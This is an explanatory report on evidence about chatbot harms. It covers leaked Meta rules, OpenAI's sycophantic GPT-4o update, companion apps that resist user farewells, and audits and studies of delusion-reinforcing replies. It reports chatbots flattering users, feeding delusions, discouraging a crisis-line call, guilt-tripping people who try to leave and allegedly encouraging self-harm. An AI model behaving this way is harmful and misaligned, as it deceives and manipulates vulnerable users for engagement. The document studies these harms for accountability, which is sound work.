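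The transcript showed what one chatbot had written to one man, but the chatbot might have been malfunctioning. Reuters also had a leaked copy of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules for the people who build and train Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

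Other news outlets had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but readers could not tell from the chats alone whether the company had failed to enforce its rules or had permitted the behaviour. The leaked document showed that staff had permitted it. The programmer Willison (2025) called such documents among the best guides to how these systems can be expected to behave, and regretted that companies keep them confidential. But Reuters described only one version of the rules, so it could not show whether Meta had loosened them over time.

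Reuters's evidence of Meta's motive came from current and former employees, who said the policies reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Two unnamed sources are weaker evidence than a document the company has confirmed, but Reuters might never have found such remarks in writing.

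A Reuters reporter also chatted with the personas four months after the death. They moved from small talk to questions about the user's love life, offered themselves as partners unless firmly refused, and often suggested meeting in person. The reporter had not asked for romance, so the test showed the personas' default behavior.

Reuters published its story 139 days after Wongbandue died. By then Meta had deleted the passages that allowed romantic role-play with children, after Reuters sent it questions earlier that month. Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults, which were closest to Wongbandue's case. It declined to provide the revised rules, so Reuters could not check the new wording.

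The next day, US senator Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg, telling Meta to preserve its records and complaining that it had retracted the rules only after they came to light (Hawley, 2025). In February 2026, the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) cited Wongbandue's death when they asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to extend its inquiry into companion chatbots to older adults.

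### How OpenAI weighed engagement against flattery

In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI did not say whether its A/B test had measured retention. The New York Times reported the answer in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

Four employees told the newspaper that users in the test were more likely to come back daily to the new version, known internally as HH. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had doubts about HH, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that the company had begun tracking usage in 2023. The article does not give the difference in return rates, so it shows which considerations prevailed but not how much engagement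 was at stake.

The interviews also showed that the correction was incomplete. OpenAI replaced HH with the March version, GG, but the newspaper reports that GG was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. Employees said the company wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Users who saw the headlines about a rollback could reasonably have thought the flattery was gone.

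The New York Times also reported that OpenAI had set aside a proposed safety measure. After the company's study with M.I.T., safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed. OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports that some users had fared badly.

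The investigation appeared about seven months after the update. Earlier reporting had been faster but relied on users' own accounts. In June 2025 the newspaper reported that ChatGPT had told a man with no relevant history of mental illness that the world was built to contain him (quoted in Longreads, 2025). In August OpenAI changed the default model to GPT-5, which validated users less. It improved its detection of distress in October, and also added break reminders and alerts for parents. It is hard to say how much of this the press caused, because OpenAI also had its own research and emails from users and, from August, faced a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

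The newspaper also found that in October 2025 Turley had declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. It reported this about a month later, so outsiders learned of pressure to make ChatGPT more engaging while OpenAI was still acting on it. The goal doesn't prove that anyone planned to increase flattery, because a company can also attract users with a faster or more accurate product.

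Employees can also tell journalists how much a company sees of its users' distress. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* features a woman who felt as though she read people's diaries for a living, and reports that the tiny group assigned to search millions of ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

### Court files and test accounts in 2026

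In 2026, leaks, court files and tests each produced important stories. The leaked OpenAI document on requests for life advice became news in November. In October, reporters could read more of Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI after redactions were removed from the complaint. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. The public learned of these conversations at least nine months after they took place, and Character.AI had added safety measures in the meantime.

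Complaints contain allegations, and the state's lawyers choose the worst conversations they have. The internal documents that both sides exchange before a trial are often more informative. *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million* (The Public's Radio, 2026) reports that in a Los Angeles case against the two companies, the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury a memo stating that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Instagram's minimum age is 13. Lawsuits may bring out similar records about companion products, but usually years after the companies made the decisions.

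Test accounts are quicker. The reporter invents a user, opens an account in the real app, starts with ordinary conversation and saves everything. Tests are more convincing if the reporter lets the chatbot raise the dangerous subject, or asks it for help that any decent product would give. After a mother sued Character.AI in October 2024 over her 14-year-old son's suicide, the magazine Futurism found many characters on the platform devoted to suicide, some of which claimed expertise in suicide prevention. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Dupré (2026) recalls that when the reporter wanted to seek human help, one character took offence and argued against calling a crisis line.

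A single chat like that proves that the behaviour exists, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in the Kentucky complaint and couldn't, which might mean that Character.AI's new safeguards worked, that the reporter used different characters, or that the behaviour was always rare. If a chatbot does something harmful in one conversation out of 100, a reporter who holds 20 independent conversations has about an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of missing it. It would take about 300 conversations to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

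AI companies can test chatbots on a scale that few newsrooms have the staff for. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports WIRED's finding that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. Just knowing that such a project exists is useful to outsiders, since a regulator or a court can then ask for its results.

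Newsrooms also restrict what their staff may pretend. When Horwitz tested Meta's controls on scam advertising for Reuters in 2025, he gave his real name, cleared the wording with lawyers, and told everyone who answered the advertisements that he was a reporter. He rejected some text that Meta's software suggested because Reuters forbids false statements. A reporter who poses as a lonely 14-year-old to test a chatbot gives false information to the chatbot and the company behind it, but doesn't deceive another customer. Editors still have to decide whether their rules allow this.

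Companies can also remove material from the places where reporters look. Meta's staff worked out which searches people in Japan used to find scam advertisements in its public library, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. They aimed to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", according to internal documents in stories reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. Meta replied that the deletions also removed the advertisements from its platforms. Similarly, a chatbot company could fix its product's answers to the few prompts in a news story without changing its general tendency. Reporters who return to a product should therefore try new prompts as well as the old ones.

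### Cases without rates

Journalists tend to report extreme cases. A family may contact a reporter after a death, but somebody who has gradually stopped calling friends probably won't. An update that made millions of people slightly more confident that they were right in their quarrels would do real damage, but no single case would be newsworthy.

The *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. That is about one in 16 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, but the reporters had no way of finding every case, so the figure is far too low as a rate of crises. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to 560,000 people. This isn't a rate of harm caused by ChatGPT, since many of them might have shown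 the same signs without a chatbot.

Critics say coverage of this kind, including the Facebook Files, exaggerates the danger. Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, told NPR that in her nationally representative survey, 43 percent of respondents said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, while 17 percent said it made them feel worse. Odgers added that alarming coverage teaches teenagers to blame their phones, which then affects the surveys. Coverage of chatbots could follow the same pattern. In August 2025, mental health experts regarded the stories of "AI psychosis" as anecdotal, though troubling enough to study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025).

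Defenders of the reporting can answer that the companies have the evidence needed to settle the matter. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford researcher whose studies found little correlation between social media and depression, told the *Journal* that the data "exists within the tech industry" and that scientists needed access to it. In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it could not have said how common the problem was. It published its first estimates that October, after months of stories about individual users.

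*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a later paper in *JMIR Mental Health* links extensive chatbot use to severe outcomes, including addiction-like attachment and self-harm. The paper also mentions possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness. But it draws on existing research, so it doesn't provide the missing rate.

The critics are right to object to stories that present a rare catastrophe as typical. Their objection is weaker against the stories about Meta's rules or OpenAI's A/B test. Whether harm is common or rare, Meta's staff approved romantic role-play with children, and OpenAI released a model that its own tone team had doubts about.

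### Secrecy, libel and lost attention

Leaks are an unreliable source of evidence. Reporters get the documents that an unhappy employee can reach and chooses to take, which may leave out the meeting where someone made a good case for a company's decision. A small companion company has fewer employees who might talk than Meta or OpenAI, and it may never write down its policies. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and the company may be able to see who opened a file. Newspapers protect employees who leak by withholding their names and sometimes the documents, but readers then have to trust the newspaper.

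Libel law affects what a story can claim. In the United States, a prominent company that sues must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In England, the publisher has to prove that the statement was true. A sentence blaming a chatbot for a death is therefore riskier than one quoting the transcript. Both countries also protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, which is probably one reason so many stories about chatbots begin with a lawsuit.

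Even a successful story may have only a short effect. Senator Edward Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, sent after the Reuters articles, cites both those articles and a letter he had sent Meta about its chatbots in September 2023. In the two years between, Meta had retired the celebrity version of Billie but kept a variant that flirted. A reporter who has published a test has little reason to repeat it every month, because "no change" is rarely news. A company that changes its product under pressure can change it back once reporters move on. An outside body with power over the product can make the effect last longer, as when an app store removed Talkie after a press investigation.

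### Which whistleblowers the law protects

In the United States, an employee who knows that a chatbot manipulates its users may have to describe the problem as something else to get legal protection. All eight of Haugen's complaints to the SEC, including the one about harm to children, accused Facebook of misleading investors, according to Just Security's *SEC complaints fallout from the Facebook Files part 3*. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reports her lawyer's argument that a listed company must not lie to its investors or withhold material information from them, and that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protected Haugen.

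Dodd-Frank would help only some employees of chatbot companies. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2018, its protection against retaliation has covered only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who goes straight to a newspaper doesn't qualify. The employee also needs reason to believe that the company has broken securities law. There may be a case if the company has told investors that it does not optimise for time spent and an A/B test report shows that it does, but there may not be one if it has said nothing on the subject. Securities fraud law also applies to private companies that sell shares, but they usually make fewer public statements that an employee could show to be false.

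The FTC Act, the main federal law against deceiving consumers, has no comparable protection for employees, but state law can help. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. This should cover someone who reports that a companion app company lies to customers about what they are paying for. It is less certain to cover someone who reports that the company's app flatters users, because flattery is often legal.

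California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly those who report catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The protection covers employees who assess or manage critical safety risks at developers of the most advanced models, and it extends to their reports of violations of the Act itself. An engineer who discovered that an update had made a million people more dependent on a chatbot would usually not be protected, because the harm would have built up over many separate conversations. Most staff at small companion companies would also be unprotected, because those companies seldom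 train such advanced models.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is a better fit because it covers consumer protection. It protects employees who report a suspected breach of consumer law, without requiring them to show that investors lost money or that a catastrophe is possible. It can also protect employees who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time on a report or if the public is in imminent danger.

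## Academic tests of chatbots from the outside

University researchers don't need a leak or a whistleblower to find out how often a chatbot flatters people. They borrow a method from economists, who have sent employers matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counted the replies. To test a chatbot, researchers write scenarios, run them on the product, score the replies against a rubric and compare the scores with a standard.

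Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot takes the user's side in quarrels. They collect a few hundred accounts of quarrels, including many in which the narrator behaved badly. They submit each account several times, because the same prompt can produce different replies, and use a fresh chat each time so that earlier messages don't affect the reply. People or a model judge then mark whether each reply sides with the narrator. A second marker scores some of the same replies to check that the rubric gives consistent results.

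Researchers can learn whether a chatbot is too agreeable by comparing its responses with what people say about the same quarrels, but this comparison doesn't show whether the chatbot has changed.

### How often chatbots side with the user

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with people. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as forging a former supervisor's signature by pasting it onto a document. They then used a language model to measure how often each of the 11 endorsed what the user had done or planned.

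On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They sided with 51 percent of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful actions. The 49 percent appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase, because the researchers chose Reddit posts whose writers got no support from the community, and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39 percent of the time, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87 percent, more than double the human rate.

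The human answers to those requests came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend. For the posts about quarrels, the researchers also used paid online workers' judgments as a baseline, and the findings held up.

They then ran three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Participants who got flattering replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined quarrels and by 25 percent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 percent. The effects were smallest in the third experiment, which was the most realistic,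 but they came from a single conversation.

The experiments had no neutral condition, and the researchers had found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The flattering chatbot was instead compared with one that disapproved of what the participant had done, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than from flattery.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the source 6 to 9 percent more and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants who believed an AI had written it thought less of it but were swayed just as much. An outsider monitoring customer ratings might therefore see them rise as a chatbot becomes more flattering.

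Other researchers can look for drift by running the same scenarios on later models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits with such measures before a company releases a model.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited how six companion apps respond when users try to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each app, and two people independently marked the ones that used guilt, curiosity, pressure or a refusal to let the user go.

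PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59 percent of farewells, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.AI to 26.5 percent and Chai to 13.5 percent. The average across the five apps was 37.4 percent. In some of the manipulative replies, the character grabbed the user by the arm. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave, but it doesn't show that the other companies decided theirs shouldn't. The researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users write many of those. A model trained on romantic fiction may also produce a clingy lover without anyone at the company asking for one.

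De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. After the plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also prolonged the chat, but their effects were smaller. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the prolonged conversations, and in 75 percent of them the person had repeated that they were leaving.

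An extra minute and a half does not show dependence, and these participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The long-term effect is unknown, but users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describe companions that constantly asked for reassurance and made them feel responsible for the companions' well-being.

In a last experiment, 1,137 people read the chatbot's replies and said how they would react. The arm-grabbing reply and the plea not to leave made them more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The promise of one more thing, which had held people longest, made them no more inclined to do either than a neutral farewell did. A company that responded only to complaints would therefore remove the crude tactics and keep the most effective one. An audit that counts every tactic can find that one even if nobody complains.

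Anyone could use these rates as a baseline, but only to detect large changes. A repeat of the audit with 200 farewells could reliably detect a rise in Character.AI's rate from 26.5 percent to about 40 percent, but not to 30 percent. It would also miss pressure from the app's design rather than the character's words. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) looked for such pressure by recording and annotating the screens of five companion apps, and found many manipulative designs and game-like features. It also cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, so audits of five or six leave nearly all unexamined.

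### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the app and through the API

Researchers usually test chatbots through the API because it is quick and cheap, and assume that the results apply to the app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked that assumption by running the same scenarios through both the API and the app.

The language model Kimi K2 played a trusting person with a taste for big ideas. It was instructed to follow the chatbot into delusion but not to lead it there. Of the 14 opening messages, five suggested the beginnings of mania or psychosis, five raised a conspiracy theory, and the other four covered subjects such as whether the chatbot was conscious. The researchers used each message to start 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the chat interface, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Research assistants pasted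 the chat interface messages by hand into paid ChatGPT accounts. For the API, the researchers used the versions that OpenAI offered as equivalents of the models in ChatGPT.

Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several.

| Average score per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat interface | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat interface |
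|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalating the story or emotion | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, and about an eighth as much helpful behaviour. GPT-5's results differed much less between the two, with slightly more harmful behaviour in the chat interface.

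Each column rests on only 14 conversations, and some of the gaps are more certain than others. Assuming the conversations are independent, the published standard errors put GPT-4o's gap in harmful behaviour at 5.3 points, plus or minus about 3.9, with 95 percent confidence. That gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. For sycophancy alone, GPT-4o's gap is 0.3 points, plus or minus 1.0, which could easily be chance. The API version clearly fed delusions more, but the study doesn't establish that it praised users more.

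The comparison between the two models is more reliable. In the chat interface, GPT-5 had less than a third of GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour and about half its score for sycophancy. Both differences are well outside the margins of error. This is independent evidence that OpenAI made its product less flattering in August 2025. GPT-5 still scored higher for sycophancy than for pushing back.

The researchers could not tell why GPT-4o behaved better in the chat interface. Hidden instructions or filters may have helped. ChatGPT could also switch models during sensitive conversations, and nothing indicates that the API did this. Some of the replies the assistants graded as GPT-4o's may therefore have come from a different model, which might explain why the chat interface scored 40 times as high for referring users to help.

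The chat interface's protection, whatever it was, faded as conversations went on. In the early turns, the interface reinforced delusions and escalated much less than the API, but after about turn 15 the two were equally bad. One assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help at first and then began to escalate rapidly around turn 7, which a five-turn test would have missed.

### One API name, two months apart

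The study's most direct evidence of drift came from testing the same API name twice. Kirgis and colleagues took their openings from Spiral-Bench, a leaderboard project that had run them through the API in mid-August 2025, soon after GPT-5's launch. In that first test, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When the researchers repeated the test in early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. A model judge graded both rounds. The human graders, who saw only the October replies, found a smaller lead for helpful behaviour, 5.05 to 1.95.

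A real change in GPT-5 is a much more likely explanation than a difference in method between the two teams that ran the tests, because GPT-4o's scores stayed about the same between August and October.

OpenAI's documentation said that the API name pointed to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT was currently using, so programmers could expect the model behind it to change. Repeating the test revealed an improvement but not the decision behind it. The change may have been deliberate, because OpenAI was improving how ChatGPT handled distress at the time. Anyone who tested GPT-5 in August and published in October would have described a version that had since been replaced.

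Other limits apply to the whole study. The two human graders often disagreed about sycophancy, with a correlation of only 0.21 between their scores, although the main results held with either grader. Nobody had checked Kimi K2's behaviour against that of real users. The rubric could also reward strange conversations. In one, the simulated user kept typing while reporting that they had called a crisis line, ridden in an ambulance and arrived at the hospital, and GPT-5 responded positively throughout.

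### What an API audit can establish

A larger study found that the API made chatbots look better, so researchers cannot treat API results as an upper limit on the harm. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chat interface, within seconds of each other, between March and May 2026.

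The sycophancy test used 100 Reddit quarrels, each paired with a rewritten version that reversed who was in the wrong. A chatbot that sides with the narrator in both versions is flattering the narrator in at least one. The models avoided this in 79.1 percent of pairs through the API but in only 67.2 percent in the chat interface. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 72.6 to 44.2 percent. Only GPT-5.3 Instant did better in the chat interface, and that slight difference could be due to chance.

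Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding system prompts that people had circulated online barely changed the average gap between the two across all their tests, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the API's other settings didn't reliably close the gap either. They could not confirm that the app and the API used the same model, so some of the gap may come from companies serving different models.

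An audit that uses only the API therefore describes what programmers get, and it could overstate or understate the problem for ordinary users. This applies to the GPT-4o results of Cheng and colleagues, who used the API version. The API is still the cheapest way to detect changes, but an API monitor might have missed the system prompt change that OpenAI made to curb the flattery of April 2025.

Wang and colleagues released a tool that operates chatbot websites automatically, so researchers don't have to paste messages by hand. They limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours. At that pace, the roughly 1,090 conversations needed to detect a rise in flattery from 20 to 25 percent would take about a day with one prompt each, or more than two weeks with 20 turns each.

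### Memory and long use

Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, and Wang and colleagues switched memory off, so that one conversation could not affect the next. This made their comparisons cleaner but excluded the effects of memory, which may increase flattery.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without each student's history. A memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1, so a chatbot can have a memory without becoming more flattering. The profile also had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, but the full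 conversation history raised that model's agreement by 25 percent, and even an invented history unrelated to the student raised it by 15 percent.

How a product stores memories may matter as much as what it remembers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that read the plain chat history with models that used one of three memory systems, which extract notes from that history. The memory systems made the models more likely to abandon a correct answer in favour of the user's belief, and much of the increase came from the extraction step. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that turning memory on made replies more deferential for users with very different backgrounds.

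These studies used memory that researchers set up themselves, so the results may not carry over to the memory features inside ChatGPT or Gemini. They suggest that a chatbot can grow more flattering to one person without any update, because its notes on that person grow. An auditor could look for this by keeping some test accounts for months, running scripted chats on them, and opening new accounts for each round of tests. If the chatbot became more flattering on both old and new accounts, the company would probably have changed the product, but if it did so only on the old ones, memory would be the likelier cause.

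### Terms of service, bans and ethics rules

The longer an auditor keeps an account, the more time the company has to find and close it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or even legal action. Wang and colleagues warn that terms may restrict automated use of a chatbot's website even for research, and they kept their pace low partly to avoid setting off bot detection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy laxly, but that many researchers were still hesitant to test its models. If an account is banned during a study of drift, the researchers lose its history as well as the subscription.

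Testing how a chatbot treats children is harder still. University ethics boards mainly protect human participants, which a chatbot isn't, but a researcher posing as a 13-year-old has to give the company a false age. A companion app might also respond with sexual material about a child, which can be illegal to possess. Canadian law, for example, covers some written material as well as images. Recruiting real teenagers would avoid the false age but expose them to the replies the researchers are worried about.

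Ethical limits affect research on adults too. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes quarrels to avoid distressing participants, so their experiments can't show what flattery does to someone in a crisis. Ethics board restrictions kept De Freitas and colleagues from sharing their experiment transcripts, so other researchers can't rescore them.

### Slow publication and retired models

Academic results often arrive after the product has changed. Cheng and colleagues released a first version of their study in October 2025, and *Science* published the final one on 26 March 2026, six weeks after OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The delay had some benefit, because the final version added an experiment with 801 participants. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in October 2025 and published in April 2026. By then OpenAI had retired both versions of GPT-4o they had tested,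 so nobody could repeat that half of the study.

Working papers are quicker. De Freitas and colleagues ran their experiments in May and June 2025 and released their results by August. That is still too slow for an update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025. An academic team could have caught that update only with tests that were already running.

### A safe harbour for researchers

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its products in good faith and follow agreed rules. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for one. The California report backed the idea the following year and compared it to the protection independent security testers already have.

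Companies have been more willing to protect people who look for security flaws than people who study how a chatbot treats its users. When OpenAI began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's replies, which would include flattery. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found in 2024 that AI developers often claimed to support independent research without saying when a test would break their rules. Companies also invite researchers in, as OpenAI did with M.I.T., but the company chooses who gets access.

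*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes writing the protection into a contract between the developer and an evaluator. The contract would list the permitted tests and say when protection ends. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, and their pay could not depend on their findings. This would suit a planned examination of one company, but it would not protect a university team that wants to test ten products without asking first. It would probably also exclude most companion apps, because their makers seldom develop the advanced models the proposal covers.

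## Academic studies of real conversations and real users

Staged audits can record how a chatbot treats a test account, but they can't show emotional dependence, because there is no real user who could come to rely on the chatbot and withdraw from friends. Dependence develops over weeks in particular people, so researchers need those people's chats or their answers to questions about their lives, and ideally both. They can ask users to donate chats, work with a company that already has them, or recruit users and follow them independently.

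### Donated chats

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chats of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that the researchers advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group that removed identifying details before passing on the chats. Journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded non-English chats and chats that showed no sign of delusions.

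The chats contained 391,562 messages, so the team needed a language model to label them. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might write, six of them for sycophancy. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted each message, with the three previous messages as context. To check its scores, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing the model's answers. The model matched the human majority 77.9 percent of the time, but its reliability varied widely between codes. Its agreement with people on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely above chance.

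Moore and colleagues report markers of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages, although one chart's caption gives the figure as more than 70 percent. Both figures use a broad definition of sycophancy. One of its six codes, which fitted 36.3 percent of messages, covers restating what the user has said to show understanding, as a good listener would. Another code, much closer to flattery, fitted the 37.5 percent of messages in which the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, for instance by suggesting that an idea could be worth billions.

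The researchers selected people whose conversations had gone badly and then excluded anyone without delusions, so neither figure measures how often chatbots flatter the public. Studying 1,900 such people instead of 19 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still describe only users of this kind. The study also has no comparison group. The 80 percent figure would be much less remarkable if the same judge found sycophancy in 75 percent of messages to people who had come to no harm.

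The chats are more useful for showing how a spiral develops. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

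Donated chats can also partly make up for a missing baseline, which no new test can do. A user's exported history shows what the chatbot wrote before an update, even if nobody was monitoring it then. A researcher with several hundred histories from spring 2025 could score GPT-4o's replies to the same people before, during and after the flattering update. Users would have asked different things each week, so the comparison would be rougher than one with fixed prompts. Moore and colleagues had too few chats for this. GPT-4o accounted for 81 percent of them and GPT-5 for 11.8 percent, and the researchers drew no conclusion about differences between the two.

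### OpenAI's studies with MIT

A chatbot company can study its users' conversations without asking them to donate their chats, because it already has them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of ChatGPT traffic and a randomised trial, both by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI staff were the primary authors, and OpenAI controlled the traffic data.

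For the traffic study, OpenAI ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as a lonely user or a chatbot using a pet name. No person read the conversations, and OpenAI kept only the labels. It focused particularly on "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Among about 6,000 who wrote mostly in English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in over half their conversations. This small group would be barely noticeable in an average across all users.

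OpenAI also followed individual power users over three months. Signs of emotion stayed level or declined for most of them and increased for a minority. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in users' lives caused the increases. OpenAI could check them against its records of which model version each user received, which outsiders don't have.

The trial recruited 2,539 people, and the 981 who finished used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging one, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

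OpenAI had produced the engaging voice by rewriting the system prompt, so the trial was close to an experiment on drift. In the revised version of their full report on the trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Phang and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis in which both voices had better results after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is risky because the voice may itself affect how long people stay.

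The trial could have missed a modest effect. Each voice or text group had about 327 people. With two groups of that size, the smallest difference a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2/327), or 0.22, standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ). Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower that limit somewhat. A smaller shift could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

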